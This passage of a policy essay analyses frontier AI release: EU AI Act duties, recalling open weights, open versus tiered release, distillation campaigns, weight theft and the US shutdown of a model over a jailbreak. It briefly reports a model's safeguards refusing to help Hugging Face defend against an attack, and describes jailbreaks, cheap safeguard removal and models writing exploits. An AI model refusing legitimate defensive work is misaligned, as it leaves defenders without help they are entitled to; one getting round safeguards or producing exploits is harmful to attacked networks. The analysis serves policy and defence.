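Models that pose systemic risk do not qualify for this exemption. The model in the running example took 0.8 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, eight times the level at which the Act presumes such a risk. The company would therefore have to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, whichever licence it chose. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release.

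Someone who modifies a published model can become its "provider", the Act's term for whoever is legally responsible for supplying it. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the model in the running example, the threshold would be about 0.27 × 10²⁶ calculations, enough to train a very large model.

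Removing safeguards takes far less computing power than the Commission's threshold. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent of the 550 billion in the original training. If each token takes roughly the same computing power in both cases, an attack of that relative size would use about 1/600 of the threshold amount. The rule protects small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes from heavy obligations, but it also lets someone make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider. Criminal law can still punish what that person does with the model.

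Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal means preventing further supply. The Act defines recall as a measure aimed at getting a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled. This definition covers complete AI systems, so it is not entirely clear how it applies to a model on its own.

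The developer of a hosted model can comply with a withdrawal or recall request by switching the model off. To withdraw an open-weight model, the developer would have to delete the file from its page and ask hosting sites to remove their copies. For a recall, it could also end users' licences, publish a warning and ask everyone it can identify to delete the file, but it could not delete copies on other people's computers. Because the definition of a recall refers to the measure's aim, a developer that had taken all these steps could argue that it had complied even if people were still using the model.

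Withdrawal works best when it is quick. If people download the model in the running example 1,000 times a day, taking it down after one day leaves 1,000 copies, while taking it down after a month leaves 30,000. If 95 per cent of the people with those 30,000 copies obey a recall, 1,500 copies remain. These probably include the copies held by the people the Commission was most worried about, and anyone who has one could upload it again.

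A recall would be more effective against businesses, which have customers and assets in Europe. A company that kept selling a hospital system built on the recalled model would risk a great deal for little benefit. The Commission could therefore remove a model from most commercial products without retrieving it from private users. That would help if the model gave patients bad advice, but not if the problem were its ability to break into networks.

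### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open release accept much of this. On July 24, 2026, a group of American technology companies published a letter defending the practice, in which they conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer’s control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter. By August 3 it had more than 270 signatories, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

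The signatories argue that keeping a model closed does not in itself make it safe, since it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies control all the leading models, a failure at one of them affects everyone who depends on it. Open weights let many more people look for faults and develop safeguards. They also let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without paying to train one. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing.

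Hugging Face's response to the July attack by OpenAI's agents supports their argument about defence. Its head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not identify Hugging Face as the defender. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, the company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and contained the attack very quickly. Hugging Face hosts open models and signed the letter, but its account describes a real weakness of hosted access, since a victim may not have time during an attack to persuade a developer that it deserves an exception.

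Open weights also give researchers control over their own tools. Once a team has downloaded a model, the developer can no longer secretly weaken it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or retire it halfway through an experiment. Another university can run the same file years later to check the result. Tse and colleagues add that some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights. But without the training data and code, nobody can repeat the training, so researchers still have to trust the developer's account of how it made the model.

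Most of the researchers who gain this control did not build the model. If the five want to stop others from using their model for attacks, their company can no longer help them once the weights are published. But an academic who wants to study the model no longer needs anyone's permission.

The letter's signatories also have commercial interests. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the large companies behind the letter do business in open models, and that many want to reduce the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. It also relays a New York Times report that both Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said he had taken no part in talks with the administration about a ban. Both companies had a commercial interest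 in restrictions too, because cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on their prices.

### The case for release in tiers

People who favour tiered release want openness to depend on how dangerous a model is. Özcan and her co-authors at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would let a developer publish weights only when it has credible evidence that it can manage the risks. They object that one company can currently judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after minimal testing.

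Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Small models for teaching could be entirely open. More capable models for research and business might require users to register, with stricter conditions as capability rises. The most capable models would be available only to vetted organisations through controlled access, and nobody could download their weights freely. An independent body would assign each model to the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, how independently it acts, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record.

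The five researchers' model would almost certainly fall in the top tier because of its hacking ability. The independent body would then prevent their company from publishing the weights, even if the company and all five researchers wanted to. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release as a technical strategy, in which the developer first offers partial access and watches for unexpected uses before deciding whether to publish. Staged release would suit the five researchers better. They could give defenders six months of hosted access, find out how many security holes remained, and publish only if few did.

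Tiered release depends on tests that may not be good enough. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer that must prove safety before publishing may therefore never be able to publish a powerful model, while one that only has to pass the available tests may publish a model whose dangers nobody has looked for. Toh and Jain add that testing the original model reveals little about the altered versions that other people will make. OpenAI's attack on its own model is the best answer so far to that objection, but few developers could afford to repeat it.

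### What the two sides dispute

Both sides agree that published weights cannot be recalled, but they disagree about whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's signatories say that defenders need models as capable as those used against them. Zhang replies that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to guard against them all, and cites an early survey in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term. The Hugging Face case shows that an open model can help a defender in an emergency, but one case cannot show which side benefits more overall. Advance approval for security teams might have solved that company's problem without a public release.

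Toh and Jain disagree with Tse and colleagues about who could misuse a powerful open model. Toh and Jain emphasise how cheaply people can remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues reply that running and modifying the largest models still takes expensive equipment and expertise, so the danger from those models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Both can be right, because removing a safeguard takes far fewer resources than running a very large model for months. People already use smaller models to cause serious harm. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

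A third disagreement is about how regulators should judge a new model's danger. Supporters of open release usually ask how much danger it adds to that of models already available, and gpt-oss added little by that measure. Supporters of tiers also ask how dangerous the model is in itself, because many small increases can add up to a danger that nobody would have accepted all at once. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but it recommended preparing to act if that changed. Models have become much more capable since then, so its finding is a poor guide to the most powerful ones.

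By late July 2026, the White House favoured targeted bans on some Chinese open models over a general ban, The Decoder reported. More than 200 start-ups had already written to the administration against an outright ban, which they said would hurt small companies and leave a few AI giants with a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. A targeted ban could stop American companies from selling services based on a named model, but it would not remove the model from a hacker's computer. A ban on GLM 5.2 could also deprive a company like Hugging Face of the model it had used to defend itself.

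## How long control lasts when others can rebuild the result

Suppose instead that the company in the running example publishes neither the training method nor the weights. Its control lasts until someone else can get the same results without its help. That can happen in four ways: another group discovers the method independently, a researcher takes it to a new employer, a rival distils the model, or someone steals the weights. Law and security slow some of these much more than others.

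### Independent discovery

If n groups look for the method independently, each at a constant rate of r discoveries a year, their rates add up to nr and the expected wait for the first discovery is 1/(nr) years. For example, if five groups would each need a year on average, the expected wait for the first discovery is a fifth of a year, or about 2.4 months. The chance that no group has found the method after t years is e^(−nrt).

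| Groups searching | Rate per group per year | Expected wait for the first discovery | Chance that nobody has it after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 61% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 12 months | 61% |
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 months | 8% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.8 months | 0.06% |

An announcement could shorten the wait, as the last row shows. Rivals who hear that a cheaper method exists know that the search is worth funding. If the news triples each group's rate of discovery, the expected wait falls to about 24 days. The company could also reveal that the method exists without announcing it, for example by halving its prices. The students who replicated GPT-2 in 2019 had even more help, because OpenAI had published a paper about the model.

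Neither assumption is quite true. AI researchers read the same papers and try similar ideas, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If all five groups found the method at the same moment, they would be no faster than one group, and the expected wait would be a year. The rate probably rises over time as groups learn from failed attempts and computing gets cheaper.

The first group to rediscover the method may also keep it secret. If each discovery has a one-in-five chance of leading to prompt publication, the expected wait for publication is a year rather than 2.4 months. Without publication or leaks, the last of the five groups would find the method after about 27 months on average. The company can therefore lose its monopoly on the method within months but keep a lead over most rivals for much longer.

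American trade secret law does not slow rivals who rebuild a result, because it lets them use a method they discovered independently or worked out by studying a product they obtained lawfully. A patent could stop them, but the company would have to publish the method to get one, and it would struggle to find out whether a competitor was using the method in private.

### Researchers who change employer

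If five employees each have an independent one-in-five chance of moving to a rival in a given year, there is about a 67 per cent chance that at least one will. The company can sue a former employee who uses its trade secrets, but it first has to find out what she told her new colleagues. A clause that stops her from joining a competitor is easier to enforce, because the company only has to show where she works.

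British courts, unlike California's, will uphold noncompete clauses if they are reasonable. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had used these clauses to keep some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year, while continuing to pay them. Many findings in AI go out of date within a year.

These clauses prolong the company's control but restrict the researcher. She can resign over a dangerous project, but then has to wait before joining a developer she thinks is more careful. A law that made such clauses easier to enforce could therefore weaken researchers' bargaining position while keeping the company's methods secret for longer.

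### Distillation

Distillation copies some of what a model can do without revealing how its developer trained it. A rival that distilled the five researchers' model might get better at finding security holes, but it would not learn the cheaper training method. If the company sells hosted access, it has to identify which customers are distilling the model.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers allegedly wanted to copy Claude's skill in reasoning, programming and using software tools. Anthropic also said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would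 be useful training data.

Anthropic later told American lawmakers, according to Lawfare, that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy customer could easily send, so a daily limit on each account would not have stopped them. In September, WDEZ, an American radio station, reported that Anthropic had accused seven China-based developers and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over a period starting in May. The two Alibaba figures probably overlap.

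Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, the most capable it had.

The US government made similar accusations in a joint advisory issued on September 8 by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory names companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax, and lists which American models each had targeted. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies claim that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

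TechInformed reported in February that none of the three accused companies had responded publicly to Anthropic or to requests for comment. Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, noted that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on an earlier OpenAI memo making similar accusations to a congressional committee. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights."

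Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, and information from industry partners. It says that in some cases it used the metadata to identify particular researchers. It summarised this evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the identifications.

Even if Anthropic identified the right companies, it cannot tell from its logs how they used Claude's answers. They may have used some for testing or ordinary programming rather than training. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what a rival gained, since a small set of well-chosen examples can be enough, while millions of repetitive answers might add little. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector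 as a whole. Measuring that would require the accused companies' training records.

Anthropic has an interest in how much Chinese models' progress depends on copying, because it supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. Critics say the rapid progress of Chinese models shows that those limits have failed. Anthropic replies that the progress depends significantly on abilities taken from American models, and that copying them on this scale also requires advanced chips. This may be right, but nobody has measured how much of the progress comes from copying.

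DeepSeek's R1 shows how hard it is to separate distillation from independent discovery. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept its training details secret. About four months later, DeepSeek published R1's weights, with comparable results and an account of its own method. According to Just Security, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek could have done so and also made discoveries of its own.

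Contracts do little to stop distillation by a company that opens accounts under false names in a country where the developer does not sell its service. Anthropic says resellers run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace any it closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

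Just Security argues that the US government should use its existing legal powers against distillation in escalating phases. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the government's own plan will deter Chinese developers. AI companies can also compare patterns across accounts, share warning signs with one another and check customers' identities more carefully. Distillers often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on these groups, which means honest researchers have to prove more about themselves to use Claude.

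### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them online. Thieves working for a government would have more reason to keep a stolen model secret, so the owner might never learn of the theft.

Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee on competition with China in 2026 that American AI companies face ordinary theft and espionage as well as newer techniques such as distillation. Companies' methods can be stolen too. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. According to the indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, more than a year before Google discovered the uploads.

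The European and Californian duties to secure weights can delay theft but cannot guarantee preventing it. Limiting how much data can leave the servers is especially useful because the weights are such a large file. If they take up one terabyte and only ten gigabytes a day can leave unnoticed, copying them takes 100 days, which gives the company many chances to detect the theft. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025. These controls don't protect the training method, because it might fit on a few pages.

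### Measuring the lag

Outsiders can rarely tell which route a rival took, but they can measure how long it took to catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch used the index to compare the best open-weight model available with past leading models, and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

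This way of measuring the lag favours open models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times with different samples of the test scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. Requiring the open model to have the higher central estimate would lengthen the lag to six months. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate more on the public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public test results, and leading companies do not always release their best models. These points suggest that the true lag is longer.

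*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured the lag in hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically trained beginner could solve to ones that need an expert, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. In one 32-step exercise, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

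AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer exercises. The simulated networks also had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. However, AISI did not adjust its tests to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

| Measurement | Ability | Period or model | Lag |
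|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The two organisations used different tests, so the last two rows do not show that open models fell further behind during 2026. But AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking ability jumped in April. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws but was far behind the leading American models. It mentions distillation as a possible explanation. If American developers' safeguards block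 the most dangerous answers, a model trained on their models' answers has fewer dangerous examples to learn from.

These lags are measured from a model's release, not from when its developer finished building it. If a developer uses a model privately for three months before release, it has the ability to itself for three months longer than the lag suggests. The figures also cover only open-weight models, and a rival with a closed model may catch up sooner.

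### What a few months are worth

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, argues that restricting a dangerous model helps only briefly because other models soon match it. GLM-5.2 supports his point. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June, the month of the model's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could bypass its safeguards.

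But a temporary lead can still prevent harm if defenders use it, which is why the five researchers asked for a six-month delay. Defenders can do a lot in less time than that. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting early access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed roughly 420 in the previous 14 months.

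A security patch protects people only after they install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw is. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview used 18 Firefox patches to build eight working attacks without human help. Open models can now do this too. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users.

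Suppose attackers will have a similar open model in 150 days, and finding and repairing the flaws takes 60. Browser users who install the repairs within another 30 days will be protected 60 days before attackers have the model. A hospital that needs 180 days to install them, because it must test every update on its medical equipment, will finish 90 days too late. The blogger jyn thinks developers should use the current lead to find and fix flaws across the industry, and agrees that getting the fixes installed is the hard part. A critic of open release cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says criminals can change their tactics in a week but hospitals cannot.

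Restricting the company's model gives defenders extra time mainly until an open model matches it. If that happens after five months, a year-long restriction gives them little protection in the last seven. The company can affect how soon it happens, because a widely sold model is easier to distil. It can also let defenders use the model from the first day of the restriction.

Developers of open-weight models can briefly delay their release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Two weeks may be enough to warn software makers about the worst flaws, but few hospitals could install the fixes in that time.

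Delay is less useful for the training method, because no patch can counter it. Withholding the method keeps some groups from building powerful models for a while, which may prevent some harm. Beyond that, the delay helps only if people use it to improve safeguards or prepare for the cheaper models that follow. If the company spends those months selling its own model and nobody else prepares, the delay mainly benefits the company.

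A few months are also too short to pass most new laws. The United States took more than 14 months to replace its policy on dangerous biology research, even though the government could do so without Congress. A legislature that began drafting a law when the company announced the model would probably still be debating it when the first open-weight equivalent appeared. A regulator could make use of a four-month lead if it already had the power to restrict the model and experts able to test it.

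## When the state takes the decision

In June 2026 the US government used existing export laws against Anthropic, which had to withdraw its two newest models from all its customers and bar its own foreign employees from using them. If two of the five researchers in the running example were foreign nationals working in California, a similar order would stop them from using their own model, whatever they or their company thought of the danger.

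### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

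The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for all customers that evening.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

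On June 26, Commerce relaxed the order and let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, roughly 100 companies and federal agencies according to Quartz (2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic's foreign staff had therefore gone two weeks without permission to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until Commerce withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring it the next day.

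By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had also agreed to coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, and the next developer cannot tell from them what it would have to offer.

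### What counts as an export

American export law covers information as well as goods. If a company in San Francisco shows a controlled blueprint to an Indian engineer at the next desk, the law can treat this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. American citizens and permanent residents can see the blueprint without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, usually publishes rules that apply to every exporter. It can also privately inform a single company that it now needs a licence, through an "is informed" letter that takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was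 unprecedented because it applied to almost every foreigner in the world.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 744.22 of the export regulations concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order also applied to people such as Canadian schoolteachers, and it did not specify any military-intelligence use. The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

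Neither provision settles whether someone who sends a question to a hosted model receives an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them has the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who work with the weights directly. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. In the running example, the company might have to repair its safeguards without two of the five people who understand the model best.

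Some of the model's answers might also count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using certain items, including software for cyberattacks. On this theory, Anthropic might need a licence to send a foreigner instructions for such an attack. The theory would not justify blocking a recipe or a history essay unless the government could show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

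The order went further by restricting access to the model for any purpose. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, the regulations probably do not allow this, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user sees answers but not the weights or source code.

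Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version a computer runs, which is possible but laborious. The regulations do not treat sharing that runnable version with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison may understate the risk, since distillation can work with few examples. But very few users distil models, so the risk is a better reason to monitor suspicious accounts than to exclude everyone who is not an American citizen or permanent resident.

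Many legislators evidently thought existing law did not cover remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Lau and colleagues report that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. That rule concerns computing power, so it does not settle whether asking a chatbot a question involves an export.

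Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but on June 23 Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion's Canadian teams had lost access to the models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the general law for challenging federal agencies, so Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion's request, which may have left the judge nothing to decide.

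### Published weights and free speech

The order worked because Anthropic hosted both models. Once a company has published a model's weights, a letter to the company cannot recall them, and Reddie gives this as a reason open-weight models have avoided export restrictions.

Export law also favours publication, because it generally doesn't apply to technology or software that anyone can obtain without restriction. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control category for the weights of the most powerful closed models but left out published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

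A company that wants to avoid export controls has some reason to post its model's weights online, even though nobody can reverse that release. If the company in the running example keeps its model on its own servers and vets every customer, the government may claim that the company needs a licence to let its two foreign researchers use the model. If the company posts the weights online, anyone in the world can download them, and the exemption for published material may mean that nobody needs a licence.

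The government could try to prevent this by sending its letter before the company publishes. That would raise a stronger free-speech objection under the First Amendment, because American courts are especially suspicious of officials who block publication in advance. In 1999 a federal appeals court heard the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed an export licence to post an encryption program online. Two of the three judges held that the program's source code was speech, and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not let a court review a refusal.

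The court later withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its regulations before those judges ruled. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

The five researchers' paper on their training method would have the best claim to this protection, since it explains an idea to other people. The weights have a weaker claim, because nobody can read billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. The model's answers are harder to classify, because they are often ordinary prose and people may have a right to receive them even if a machine has no right to speak.

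Congress has protected "informational materials" from economic sanctions, and Legion argues that Fable's answers qualify, but that protection is in a different statute from the one Commerce used. The export regulations do exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results the researchers intend to publish. The exemption helps a university team more than the five, whose company is keeping their method secret. If the government put such methods on its control list, the company might need a licence to discuss the secret version with its foreign staff, although anyone could read a published one.

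### The case for acting at once

The government had serious reasons to worry about cyberattacks. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep these abilities from the public. If someone found a jailbreak that bypassed all the safeguards, anyone with an account could use Fable 5 for an attack.

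David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown how to do something close to this. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw the model, and the company refused. An unnamed official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

In an emergency, a slow procedure can do more harm than a mistaken order. Suppose a broad jailbreak is circulating that lets attackers break into 100 networks a day. If the government held a ten-day hearing before acting, attackers would break into 1,000 networks, and nobody could retrieve the stolen data. If it acted immediately and turned out to be wrong, customers would lose a useful service for ten days and then get it back.

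Secrecy can also be justified. The government cannot publish the details of a jailbreak without teaching it to attackers. If its evidence comes from spying on a foreign hacking group, it may not be able to show that evidence even to the developer. It also cannot simply leave the decision to the developer, which earns money as long as the model stays on the market.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had prompted it by raising concerns with the White House. He said the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. He added that such letters don't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

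OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month, so the general fear was realistic. Whether Fable posed an emergency in June is another matter.

### How well the order fitted the danger

Anthropic tested the jailbreak on other models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could also write code to exploit one of those flaws. If this is right, the order took very little away from attackers, who could still use a Chinese model that the American government had no power to switch off.

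The company ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the government has not published evidence that contradicts them. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders also argued that Fable was not uniquely dangerous, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

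Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." It argues that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing every model that has a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. The company has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure.

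Nationality was also a poor guide to who might misuse the model. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that foreign attackers could disguise their location, and that the order did not stop an American from forwarding the model's answers abroad. The shutdown also deprived both foreign and American defenders of the model.

R Street also objects that the government singled out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Other models had the capabilities that worried the government, but their developers received no such order. But later that month, OpenAI said it was complying with a similar government request to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners," as NDTV Profit (2026) reports. The government's concern evidently extended beyond Anthropic, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

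Such requests are now harder to refuse. Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any compulsory licence. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not accept the invitation.

Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether he had compared Fable with other models, whether he had followed the consultation process that they believe § 4817 requires, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain permission. The last question is the most urgent for a company that receives an order, because its researchers cannot tell when they have fixed a fault if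 the company doesn't know which fault it has to fix.

The Atlantic Council proposes a procedure that would answer most of these questions. Commerce would publish its criteria in advance and could restrict a model only after CAISI made a written finding. The government would have to show broad, continuing harm and send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The restriction would expire after 30 days unless new evidence supported renewing it, and the company could appeal.

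In the Fable shutdown, the written finding would have mattered much more than the 30-day limit. CAISI would have had to explain why Amazon's results were an emergency when older models could produce them too, and Anthropic could have contested that explanation. The limit would not have shortened the shutdown, since Commerce lifted its controls after 18 days.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress would have a judge decide whether to stop a model. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page text is dated September 29 and that its findings section and some of its penalties are blank. The text doesn't name its author, but Anthropic has confirmed circulating it.

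The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and most of its duties would fall on the largest developers. Outside evaluators would assess each developer's models every 180 days. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

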